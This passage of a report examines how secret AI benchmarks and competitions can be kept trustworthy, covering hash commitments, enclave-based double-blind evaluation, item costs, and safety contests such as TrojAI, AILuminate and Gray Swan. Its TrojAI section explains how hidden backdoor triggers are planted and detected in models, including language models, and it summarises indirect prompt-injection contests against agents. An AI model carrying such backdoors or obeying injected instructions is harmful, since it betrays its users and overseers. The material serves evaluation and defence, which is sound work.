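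These rules make cheating harder because people in more than one group would have to cooperate. They don't prove anything to an outsider, who still has to believe that everyone follows them. The easiest improvement is for organisers to disclose before the test who paid for the items, who owns them and who has seen them. Epoch has promised to do this for future work.

### A hash commitment, step by step

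An organiser can use a hash function to prove that it didn't change the test. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a standard choice, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string, or to recover an unknown file from its string.

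In a competition, the organiser would use it like this:

1. Before the submission freeze, pack the items, the answer key and the scoring code into one file.
2. Add a long random string to the file.
3. Compute the hash and publish it where the organiser can't edit it later. Entrants keep copies.
4. Score the entries.
5. Release the file, including the random string.
6. Anyone can now compute the hash of the released file and compare it with the published one.

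The random string stops people from finding the answers by hashing guesses. An answer key to 40 yes/no questions has only about a trillion possible versions, and one graphics processor could hash them all within minutes. Cruz and Aji would instead hash an encrypted archive, which also hides the contents. In that case the organiser should also publish a hash of the decryption key, so that it can't later pick a key that decrypts the archive to different contents.

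If the hashes match, the organiser had this exact file on the day it published the hash. Somebody else may still have had a copy, so a hash would not have settled the FrontierMath dispute. The items may also be poor. The harness may have used a different file, but outsiders can check this by rerunning an open model on the released items. An organiser could also publish hashes of several tests and later reveal the one that suited a favoured entrant, so the rules have to name a single hash in advance.

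The public can check a hash only when the organiser releases the file. For items that stay secret, Wohnig and colleagues propose showing reviewers a few, chosen using a public source of randomness so that the author can't predict which ones. An organiser could hash each item separately so that reviewers can check the ones they see. However, a small sample can miss problems that affect only a few items. If five of 100 items are faulty or altered, a check of ten will miss all five 58% of the time. If 20 are, it will miss them all about 10% of the time.

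### Frozen models and a common harness

Hashing also works for a downloadable model. The organiser hashes the weights when an entrant submits them, and anyone can later check that the public download is the same model.

It is harder to confirm which version of a hosted model was tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a company may have a reason to swap versions between the test and the sale, because the version that does best in a safety test may be less useful to customers. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. This would show whether two evaluations claim to cover the same model, but the company would still have to apply the identifiers honestly.

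Cruz and Aji propose that the harness send a few items twice and flag any model whose answers change. This could catch a company that updates its model halfway through the test. It wouldn't catch one that used a special version throughout, and some models' answers vary from run to run even when the company hasn't changed anything. The organiser can allow a stronger check by publishing the items and the model's answers straight after scoring. Customers can then send the same items to the commercial version and see whether it behaves similarly, as long as they do so before the company trains on those items.

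If the organiser had run both o3-mini tests in the same harness, there would have been much less uncertainty about the two scores. Cruz and Aji propose that organisers freeze the settings before the test and log each entry's version, running time and failures. Operators who found a scoring bug would have to announce it, fix it and rerun every entry. Outsiders can check the code and logs afterwards, but they have to trust that the logs are complete.

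Contracts against logging are weaker evidence, because they give the organiser grounds to sue but can't show what happened on a company's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written on behalf of Google DeepMind, says such safeguards have long kept test prompts confidential. That may be true, but outsiders can't verify it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google and its partners, warns that prompts could still slip into training data by accident.

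### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Bucknall and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a mutual privacy problem, because the company wants to protect its model's valuable weights and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret. To run the test, either the evaluator needs access to the weights or the company needs the questions.

Google DeepMind and four partners tested a way round this in the summer of 2026. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, in a secure enclave, where the chip encrypts the memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on outside audits of AI companies, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Singapore's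 AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

An enclave can prove to both sides what software it is running through a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it. As the enclave starts, the hardware records a hash of each layer of software and signs the list with the key. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect.

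The full procedure that Trask and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the attestation before they send anything.
3. The company uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and any code for analysing the answers.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but a program first checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as ordinary matrix arithmetic, that can't send data out.
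5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on.

In the MLCommons evaluation, AVERI alone decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. That figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, and they give no measurement from the pilot. They say the main obstacle now is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

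The partners published no safety score for the model, so the public learned nothing about how safe it is. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale numbers. AVERI took no payment for the work, though its policy lets it accept free model access from AI companies, including Google DeepMind. The pilot is evidence that the method can work with a real commercial model and real secret prompts. It was a clear advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

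### What the evaluators still had to trust

An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model under test, so the evaluators relied on Intel and Nvidia chips to keep secrets from Google.

Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version because each build uses private signing keys. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed-source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

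The most serious gap was in step 4. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with open libraries would have been too much work for the project, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or limit it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The uninspected code had access to the prompts, so the evaluators had to trust that Google had not written code to copy them out.

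This is still much better than an ordinary API call, because Google would probably have had to make a deliberate effort to get the prompts.

The enclave also doesn't show that Google sells the same model it loaded for the test. To show that, the company would have to run its commercial service in an enclave too, and let outsiders compare the hashes of the weights. The pilot's model fitted on a single graphics processor, but most models that matter for safety are too large for that. Trask and colleagues leave clusters of encrypted processors to future work.

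### Whether an enclave would make reuse safe

A hosted model would be about as safe to test as one running offline if evaluators could inspect or restrict all the code, and someone other than the developer ran the machines and checked the attestation. Organisers could then reuse a large test within the statistical limits discussed earlier. MLCommons, for example, has 12,000 private AILuminate prompts in each language. If the worst-case formula for yes/no items applies, a developer could receive about 100 exact scores on a test of that size before the possible gain reached two percentage points.

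The August pilot doesn't yet justify this. An organiser with valuable test items should still treat them as used once they have run alongside code that nobody outside the company has read.

Even a perfect enclave would leave one leak that is specific to safety work. Evaluators usually describe the failures they find so that the developer can fix them, and a useful description also reveals roughly what the test asked. AVERI's confidential report to Google may have helped make the model safer, but the more detail such a report contains, the less informative a second run on the same prompts would be.

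### The LLM Olympiad proposal

Cruz and Aji's plan combines most of these safeguards and also keeps the types of task secret, as well as the items. Entrants would know the format, time limits and scoring rules from a published syllabus, but not whether they would have to solve logic puzzles or extract facts from reports. An example syllabus allows 12,000 characters of input and 30 seconds per item.

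Hiding the task types makes it harder to train a model on a test's usual style of question. Truong and colleagues find some support for this in economics. In one model, an employer announces that it will choose at random between two bonus schemes, so workers put effort into everything either scheme might reward. This can beat the best fully announced scheme if workers know their own strengths better than the employer does and dislike risk. AI developers do know their own strengths better than organisers do, but it's less clear that they dislike risk.

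Cruz and Aji propose ranking standalone models separately from systems that use tools, and routing every tool call through the organiser's server. Their timetable takes 15 to 22 weeks, from the call for tasks to the release of everything. For a pilot, they suggest five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 items each.

The small number of tasks is the main weakness. Suppose a model's ability varies between types of task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its average over eight tasks then has a standard error of about seven points as a measure of general ability, even if each task has hundreds of items. Cruz and Aji would therefore report each task separately and add more tasks in later years. They count a pilot as successful only if, among other things, an outside group can reproduce some of the results. Parts of the plan have been tried before, such as the surprise topics that the TREC contests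 for search engines have used for years, but nobody has yet reported a trial of the whole design.

### PeerBench

Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype called PeerBench, a continuous service that keeps a bank of hidden tests and replaces them a few at a time.

Registered contributors write the tests and commit to them with a hash. The system runs each test on every model registered at that time, and at least three reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. When a test leaves the bank, the platform publishes it with the models' answers, the scores and the reviews. In the full design, contributors and reviewers would also put down a deposit and lose it if they misbehaved.

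Each test is weighted by 0.7 times its average rating plus a bonus of up to 0.6 for the author's reputation, with negative totals set to zero. A test with an average rating of −0.8 would therefore still count slightly if its author had the highest reputation. Reviewers earn their own reputation by agreeing with the consensus and can see each other's ratings of the same test, so the easiest way to look reliable is to copy the others. Hiding the ratings until everyone has voted would help prevent this.

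Wohnig and colleagues accept that the fairest test is one written before a model's release, given to all models at once and then thrown away. They consider this extremely demanding for test writers, and developers would have to wait for the next round. In their prototype, they prioritise scoring new models immediately on the questions already in the bank, but they also plan sessions that test models together on single-use questions.

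Scoring a new model immediately is risky because the company may have logged some of the tests when its earlier model answered them. PeerBench therefore treats a new model's first score as preliminary until every test that was in the bank before the model arrived has been retired, by which time the company may have released another model.

### Whether secrecy hides too many mistakes

The strongest objection to lasting secrecy is that outsiders can't find errors in a test they can't read. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch finished updating the test in June, about 19 months after announcing it. It had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

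Outsiders could check only a small public sample of the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Its changelog records that one of those public problems was misworded, and that several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. Any mathematician who tried that problem could have noticed the error, but only Epoch, its contributors and OpenAI were able to check most of the others.

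Published test questions can still contain errors, but other people can find and correct them. A recheck of the 2,500 expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a public test, confirmed only 668, revised 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections. Errors can also hide differences between models. Cruz and Aji cite the school arithmetic test GSM8K, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of mistakes. On a cleaned version of the test, Llama made eight times as many as Claude.

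Secrecy also prevents other researchers from reproducing a result. An Epoch employee wondered publicly whether keeping FrontierMath private was worth the trouble it caused in explaining the scores. The employee suggested collecting 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them immediately and then publishing them.

Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle argue that robustness should come before reproducibility. That seems right when the two conflict, because reproducing a contaminated score doesn't make it less misleading. But a competition that publishes its test items after each round has to give up reproducibility for only a few weeks.

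For tests that stay secret, Truong and colleagues recommend publishing the design: what the test measures, how it produces a score and what evidence supports using it for that purpose. Outsiders could then object to the method, but a published design wouldn't have let them find FrontierMath's errors, which were in individual problems.

Before the first model takes the test, an organiser whose safety items are too dangerous to publish needs to have outside experts check every item in confidence, and should publish how many faults they found. If a fault is discovered a year later, a company may already have released a model because of a wrong safety score, whereas the organisers of a prize contest can still correct the ranking.

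## What each round costs and who pays

Organisers pay several costs again each time they replace a test, including fees for outside experts to check every item. Writing, review and trials cost more as the number of items grows. The cost of computing and expert grading grows with the number of items multiplied by the number of entries. Secure storage, appeals and permanent staff cost about the same whatever the size of the test, and organisers rarely seem to publish what they spend on these.

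### Prize money is a separate budget

The largest published sums are prizes for entrants, which are a poor guide to the cost of testing. XTX Markets' *The Progress Prize* lists a pool of $1.048 million for the first AIMO contest in 2024, but only $253,952 was for the top five teams. The rest would go to the first team to solve 47 of the 50 problems on both leaderboards, or roll over to the next year. The third contest had a pool of about $2.2 million. According to the forum thread on that contest, $1,589,248 was for reaching 47, which apparently no team did.

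ARC Prize (2026) offered $2 million across three tracks. DARPA's cyber challenge awarded at least $18 million, not counting the cost of planting the flaws and running the tests. Prizes like these pay for entrants' development work and don't make the scores more accurate.

Humanity's Last Exam instead used its $500,000 prize pool to reward people who contributed questions, which makes it a cost of measurement. *MathArena* cites the pool as an example of how expensive private tests have become. That comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 questions, or about $750 for each of the 668 that the later recheck confirmed.

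### What an item costs

Published costs per item range from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands. The school test figures below come from Wesson's *TN Ready Test Development* (2020), a brief for Tennessee's legislature, and from the National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022). The FrontierMath figures come from Epoch AI's 2024 job advert, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, and from *Scientific American*.

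| Test and date | What the figure covers | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee school tests, 2019–20 | Drafting a multiple-choice item | $223 |
| Tennessee school tests, 2019–20 | Drafting, review, trial forms and staff | About $1,070 |
| NAEP, 2022 | Writing and review | About $3,700 |
| NAEP, 2022 | Trial on students | About $36,500 |
| FrontierMath, 2024 | Authors' pay | About $375 to $1,250 |
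| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025 | Reward for a problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve | $7,500 |

Drafting accounted for about a fifth of Tennessee's total cost. Committees of teachers checked each question for errors and bias, at $37,635 a meeting, and at least 1,500 students usually answered it before it counted toward a score. Wesson stresses that the budget is illustrative, because the contract did not price every step this way.

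NAEP is unusually expensive. The National Academies panel put the typical cost of writing, reviewing and piloting an ordinary exam item at between a few hundred dollars and just under $3,000, and warned that NAEP's trial costs probably include a share of fixed costs. NAEP's item development contract cost $16.3 million a year, but the panel could attribute only about $4.4 million of that to creating and piloting items. An organiser who multiplies the price of an item by the number of items could therefore badly underestimate the total.

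The FrontierMath advert offered $300 to $1,000 a question plus $2,000 a month, with expected earnings of about $10,000 a month for a full-time question writer. That implies eight to 27 questions a month. The range in the table includes the monthly payment but not the cost of Epoch's own staff or of later correcting or removing 42% of the problems. Neither Epoch nor its sponsor, OpenAI, appears to have published the total cost.

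Human baselines add a smaller sum. ARC Prize's volunteers cost at least $59,000. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* promised each participant $150 for four and a half hours' work, plus $10,000 in prizes for the best. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records a $70,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in March 2025 for this baseline and other improvements. Paying 40 participants would have cost $16,000, prizes included, so organising such an event may cost more than paying the participants.

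### How many items to write

Suppose a test has S scored items, each item serves R rounds, and a share q of the items written survives review. Once the competition is running steadily:

- new items needed per round = S / R
- items to write per round = S / (R × q)

Suppose a test has 300 scored items, each used for one round. If 60% of the items written make it into the test and each one written costs $1,500, the organiser has to write 500 items and pay $750,000 a round. If each item is used for two rounds, the organiser writes 250 a round and pays $375,000. The first round still costs $750,000 because there are no old items to carry over.

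The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests US school students, replaces roughly a quarter of its items each round. A typical assessment has 200 items, each used for four rounds, so about 50 need replacing each time. About half of new items fail their trial, so NAEP has to write about 100 for each round. If it used every item only once, it would have to write about 400.

Hard items raise the bill twice, since they take longer to write and fewer of them survive. Suppose 75% of items are sound, and the organiser also drops any that a current model can solve. By April 2025, o4-mini could solve about 20% of FrontierMath's questions. With a model at that level, 60% of items survive. With a model that solves 60%, only 30% survive, and the organiser has to write 1,000 items instead of 500. The table shows the illustrative cost of each round:

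| Share surviving and cost per written item | Each item serves one round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, $1,500 | $750,000 | $375,000 | $187,500 |
| 30%, $1,500 | $1,500,000 | $750,000 | $375,000 |
| 30%, $3,000 | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |

Problem writers earned the Tier 4 reward only if o4-mini failed to solve their problem, so they took on some of the risk of writing problems that couldn't be used. At $7,500 per problem, 300 problems would cost $2.25 million, however many attempts the writers had to throw away. But choosing problems this way biases the test. The model used as a filter will score close to zero, and closely related models will probably do worse than equally capable ones from other companies.

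The formula assumes that cost is proportional to the number of items, so it overstates how much reusing items would save. In Wesson's illustrative budgets, releasing and replacing all of Tennessee's items instead of 30% requires 3.1 times as many new items but costs only 2.1 times as much ($8.34 million against $3.96 million). A straight line through those two points gives a fixed cost of about $1.9 million plus $565 an item.

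### Ways to cut the bill

**Partial rotation.** Until 2018, Tennessee law required at least 70% of the items on each test to be "fresh". The legislature cut this to 30%, and the state's education department expected the change to save $6.4 million a year. An item counts as fresh if it hasn't appeared on that test for two years, so the state can reuse old items after that time. This works for schoolchildren because they move up a grade and forget the items. In an AI competition, repeated items could serve as anchors for comparing scores between rounds, but only for models that run offline.

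Holding one round a year instead of four would cut the annual cost of test items alone from $3 million to $750,000. But a model released just after a yearly round would have no independent score for most of a year, and its developer may have replaced it by then. Items also go stale during long preparation, and Tennessee takes about two years to bring one from draft to scored use.

Cutting the test from 300 items to 150 halves the number of new items needed each round. It also raises the standard error of a model's score from 2.8 to 4 percentage points, if the model's true success rate is 60%.

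**Generated variants.** In automatic item generation, experts define the knowledge and skills to test, then write a template with slots that a program fills to produce many items. Reviewers can check the template instead of every item. A 2019 study by Kosh and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, found that this saves money only if a narrow subject area needs more than about 173 to 247 items. NAEP needs only a few items in each area, and a competition that covers many kinds of task would too.

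Variants also provide less information than the same number of independent items. Suppose 300 items come from 30 templates, ten from each, and a model's results on items from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 items then provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. Anyone who has seen one variant can also prepare for the other nine from its template.

A model can draft test items for experts to check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom did something similar for a test of 68 unsolved conjectures. An automatic pipeline translated 18 of them into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs, and Bloom, a mathematician, reviewed each translation. This saved people the work of drafting the translations, but people had already come up with the problems.

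If drafting is a fifth of the cost, as in Tennessee, having models draft the questions for free would save at most a fifth. The saving could be larger for research mathematics, where authors' pay is the largest cost, but only if models can write sound problems that other models find hard. People would still need to solve the problems independently, as with Korea's mathematics set. Using models could also compromise secrecy. Epoch told its FrontierMath authors not to put questions on Slack, Discord or Google Drive, and drafting them on a company's hosted model would expose them in the same way. Running an open-weight model on the organiser's own machines avoids this.

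Test items are cheapest when they come from new public events, because somebody else has already paid for them. The contest problems in *MathArena* cost nothing to write, and testing all the models on them cost about $2,000 in API fees, not counting development. However, the organiser can't control the subject, difficulty or number of items, and has to test models before their developers can train on the published problems. Few public events would supply realistic safety scenarios on a schedule.

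Unsolved problems are free too, but outsiders can solve them at any time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page records that all 68 conjectures were open in August 2026, and that people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. OpenAI solved many at once when it released more than 700 proofs. Outside solutions make later rounds hard to plan, though they don't affect a contest that runs every entry at the same time.

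### What it costs to run the models

Agents, which take many steps to complete a task, cost far more to test than models that answer each question in one step. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of such costs, gives a figure of about $9,500 for one full evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers.

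Most of these figures cover a single run of each task. Running everything in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* eight times would cost about $320,000, by the survey's estimate. In one customer-service test, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% of the time when it had to get all eight runs right. This kind of reliability matters for safety, where one bad failure may outweigh many successes. Princeton University's *HAL* site, which hosts the leaderboard, has stopped adding new models while the team works on reliability.

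Organisers of ordinary question-and-answer tests can avoid most of the computing. Researchers have cut one large suite by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. For agent tests, the largest reduction in the survey is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. A new sealed test has no earlier results to guide that selection, so the organiser would first need to try the tasks on offline models.

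Organisers can also cap what each entry may spend, as ARC Prize did in 2025 with a limit of about $50 of computing. A cap makes the comparison fairer and often reduces performance little, because expensive agents are not always better. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. But in safety tests, a low cap could hide what a well-funded attacker would achieve. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the Erdős conjectures within the limit of $300 per problem. It resolved three more when Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts, many with larger budgets. Their attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

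### Cheaper models and expensive experts

Falling model prices reduce the cost of a round least when people have to grade the answers. Between June and October 2026, the cost of running ProofCouncil on ten First Proof problems fell from $3,200 to $1,888, and the cost of running OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36. In October, First Proof still brought 30 experts together for two days. If we assume for illustration that each expert's time is worth $600 a day, the grading cost $36,000. The open-weight entry cost about $2,000 to run, which brought computing for the three systems to less than $4,000, about a tenth of the combined cost of grading and computing.

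The grading work also grows with the number of entrants. Five systems with ten proofs each, and two or three referees per proof, require 100 to 150 readings. An open contest with 200 teams would need thousands. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, First Proof has to repeat this work for every new system, whereas Lean can check another proof at almost no cost. But a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, so a Lean score partly measures skill at formalisation.

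Cheaper models make it easier to afford repeated runs and to search draft items for errors. But models have been improving as prices fall, and better models solve more of the draft items, so fewer can be kept. If that halves the share kept, the illustrative bill for items rises by $750,000, far more than an organiser would save on computing for most tests.

### Who pays

AI competitions with only a few serious entrants can't spread the cost of a test over thousands of people the way exam boards do. If five companies shared the illustrative cost of $750,000, each would pay $150,000 a round. Most university groups couldn't afford that, though it is at most 0.3% of the cost of training a frontier model, which the survey puts at $50 million to $100 million. Cruz and Aji suggest subsidising a few academic teams.

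They also hope to pay little for tasks. They call good tasks "the scarce resource" and would reward those who write them with public credit, a citable publication and perhaps an award. That may attract researchers with an unpublished result, as it did First Proof's contributors. It is less likely to attract someone asked to write 50 routine safety scenarios that must stay secret.

Outside funders can cover the shortfall. XTX Markets, for example, pays for AIMO and has no model in the contest. Foundations and governments can also pay, but their grants end, while a competition has new costs every round. An organiser therefore needs several years of funding in advance, especially if it has to commission test items long before it uses them.

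AI companies have the most money and the strongest interest in the result. Epoch AI owns the newer collection of unsolved problems, unlike the original FrontierMath problems, and has support for it from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. But so far only OpenAI has bought access to the programs that check solutions, so Epoch AI has a reason to keep OpenAI happy.

A funder can influence a competition without interfering with the scores, by deciding which subjects get a test or by declining to renew its support after an embarrassing result. Equal contributions from all the entrants would reduce any one company's influence, though companies could still withdraw together. It would be safer for them to pay for several rounds in advance into a fund controlled by an independent body, with no right to a refund if they dislike the results and no say over the test items or the report.

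## Safety competitions held so far

Governments and AI companies have paid for most safety competitions so far. The entrants can be AI models, programs that inspect models for sabotage, or people who attack models for prize money. The type of entrant affects what the organiser has to hide and what it can publish afterwards.

| Competition | Who or what competes | What is hidden | What the organiser publishes |
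|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, 2020–2024 | Programs that detect sabotaged models | The models, and which ones are sabotaged | Scores, then the models |
| AILuminate, since 2024 | AI systems | 12,000 prompts per language | Grades and a separate set of practice prompts |
| Gray Swan's contests, since 2025 | People attacking AI agents | The names of the models | Success rates and, in one contest, a few attacks |

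### TrojAI

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI competition with NIST. A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In early rounds, for example, a coloured shape on a traffic sign could make a model misread the sign. Entrants wrote programs that examined a model and estimated the probability that it had a backdoor.

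*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how a round worked. NIST trained a new collection of models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and usually split it into three sets. It published the training set so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set on its own machines, ran the detectors there without a network connection, and posted the scores. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. NIST used the third set, called the holdout, to check for adaptive overfitting.

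The first TrojAI round, in 2020, had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Several teams also met the target score on the holdout models, so the organisers concluded in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that the entrants as a group had not overfitted the test. They then prepared to publish both hidden sets and start a second round with new models. Publication carried little risk because small models that misclassify artificial traffic signs have little criminal use.

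A later analysis of the fourth round, which had 288 test models and 288 holdout models, had a similar result. Detectors often did better on the training models than on hidden ones, but not much better on the test set than on the holdout set. This matches the Kaggle evidence that ordinary entrants overfit a large hidden test set only slightly. However, NIST later kept old rounds open to new submissions, and several later rounds, including all those on large language models, had no holdout set.

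Making the models took a lot of work. NIST used 19,264 models in 27 datasets and had another 28,235 left over. Some were spares, and others were not accurate enough or had backdoors that did not work reliably enough. NIST released these too, warning in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* catalogue entry that they might be poorly trained.

### How TrojAI scores changed with the type of model

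The organisers moved from image classifiers to text models, game-playing agents, cybersecurity tools and finally large language models. They also published fewer training models to encourage more general detectors. The table gives the best scores Reese and colleagues list for detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger, one of the two main approaches. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

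| Type of model and round | Test models | Best AUC listed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Text sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Scores mostly stayed high, but only because teams did substantial new work for each type of model. Detectors could fail even on another round with the same type of model. One team's detector did well on the third round of image classifiers but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors worked better across rounds, which is some evidence that changing the test encouraged more general methods.

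The perfect score on large language models is less impressive than it looks, since there were only 12 test models, all altered versions of existing ones. Reese and colleagues say that using altered models makes detection much easier, because a detector can look for odd changes from the original. The organisers had also trained the backdoors in so heavily that a model given the first word of its secret trigger would often output the rest. This was an accidental leak, like the row order and file times in Kaggle contests, and the organisers had to change how they made backdoors.

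The official test also included only backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. The organisers later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and in the worst case detection was roughly as poor as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors had lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Keeping the test models secret prevented entrants from tuning their detectors to those models, but it didn't ensure that the models resembled what a real attacker would build.

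TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. A method's score was the share of the backdoor's effect it removed, multiplied by the share of the model's normal ability it preserved. For example, a method that removed 60% of the effect and preserved 90% of the ability would score 0.54. The best language-model entry that Reese and colleagues show scored 0.52.

They concluded that backdoor detection is feasible but transfers poorly between types of model, that complete removal is unsolved, and that large language models remain an open security problem despite the perfect scores. They also found that clean models can have natural weaknesses that behave much like backdoors. A detector that flags one of these weaknesses is marked wrong, although a buyer might well want the warning.

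### The Trojan Detection Challenges

*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy et al., 2026) reports that the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic contest on image classifiers, attracted up to 18 teams. Only five entered the track that required teams to identify where a trigger was and which class of image it affected.

The 2023 contest used a language model with 1,000 hidden triggers that made it produce unwanted outputs. Organisers gave entrants the outputs and asked them to recover the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), written by an entrant, reports a best recall of about 0.17. Random sentences scored 0.14 because the measure gave partial credit for overlapping words. Many entrants could easily find other inputs that produced the unwanted outputs. A developer who finds such an input and trains the model to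 resist it may therefore leave the real trigger in place.

In 2025, Kotowski and colleagues ran a Kaggle contest on models that forecast spacecraft data. It drew 217 teams with prizes totalling $1,000, while no TrojAI task had more than 31 teams. Kaggle's large audience probably explains much of the difference.

### AILuminate

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test, grades AI systems on how they respond to requests involving 12 kinds of hazard. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official one. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 prompts per language for each test.

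A group of specialised models marks each response as violating the standard or not. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced a version with five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most grades depend on how a system's share of violating responses compares with that of reference models. "Good" means roughly the same share, and "Very Good" means less than half of it. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit of fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

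MLCommons lets developers practise before the official test, either offline with an open evaluator or online with the same private evaluator as the official test. Practice helps developers find faults early, but it also lets them learn what the evaluator misses, and new hidden prompts wouldn't fix that. If the prompts were split randomly into practice and hidden sets, a system that does much better on the practice set has probably been tuned to it. The published grades are too coarse to show a small difference between a system's results on the two sets.

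MLCommons will retire hidden prompts when measurements show that they have become less useful, rather than on a fixed schedule (*continuous prompt stewardship*, 2026). For example, it will retire prompts that no longer distinguish between systems. It has reserve prompts to replace them, and used some of these in the double-blind pilot of August 2026. It was still building the replacement system this year.

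Retiring prompts this way saves money, but it suits capability tests better than safety tests. A mathematics problem that every model can solve is no use for ranking them, but a dangerous request that every model refuses is still worth keeping because the next model might comply. If MLCommons drops such requests, the test gets harder, and the share of violating responses can rise even if no system has become less safe. MLCommons plans to rebalance the difficulty after each change, which should limit this problem.

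It also plans to let staff, volunteers from member organisations and approved members of the public write prompts, instead of relying on contractors. That should make the prompts more varied, but more people will know some of the hidden prompts. Volunteers from AI companies would need to have no part in their employers' entries.

MLCommons arranges approved channels with each provider so that its test requests do not set off the provider's abuse detection. However, these channels also let the provider identify which requests belong to the test.

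### Gray Swan's red-teaming contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public red-teaming contests with the UK AI Security Institute and other partners. Participants look for weaknesses in AI agents by trying to make them break their rules. The organisers write scenarios, each with a task for the agent and a harmful result for the attacker to aim for. Participants write the attacks, so the contest produces most of its own test items. They don't know which company's model they are attacking.

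*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first large contest on agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which attackers could act only through material the agent read, such as emails or web pages.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
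| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

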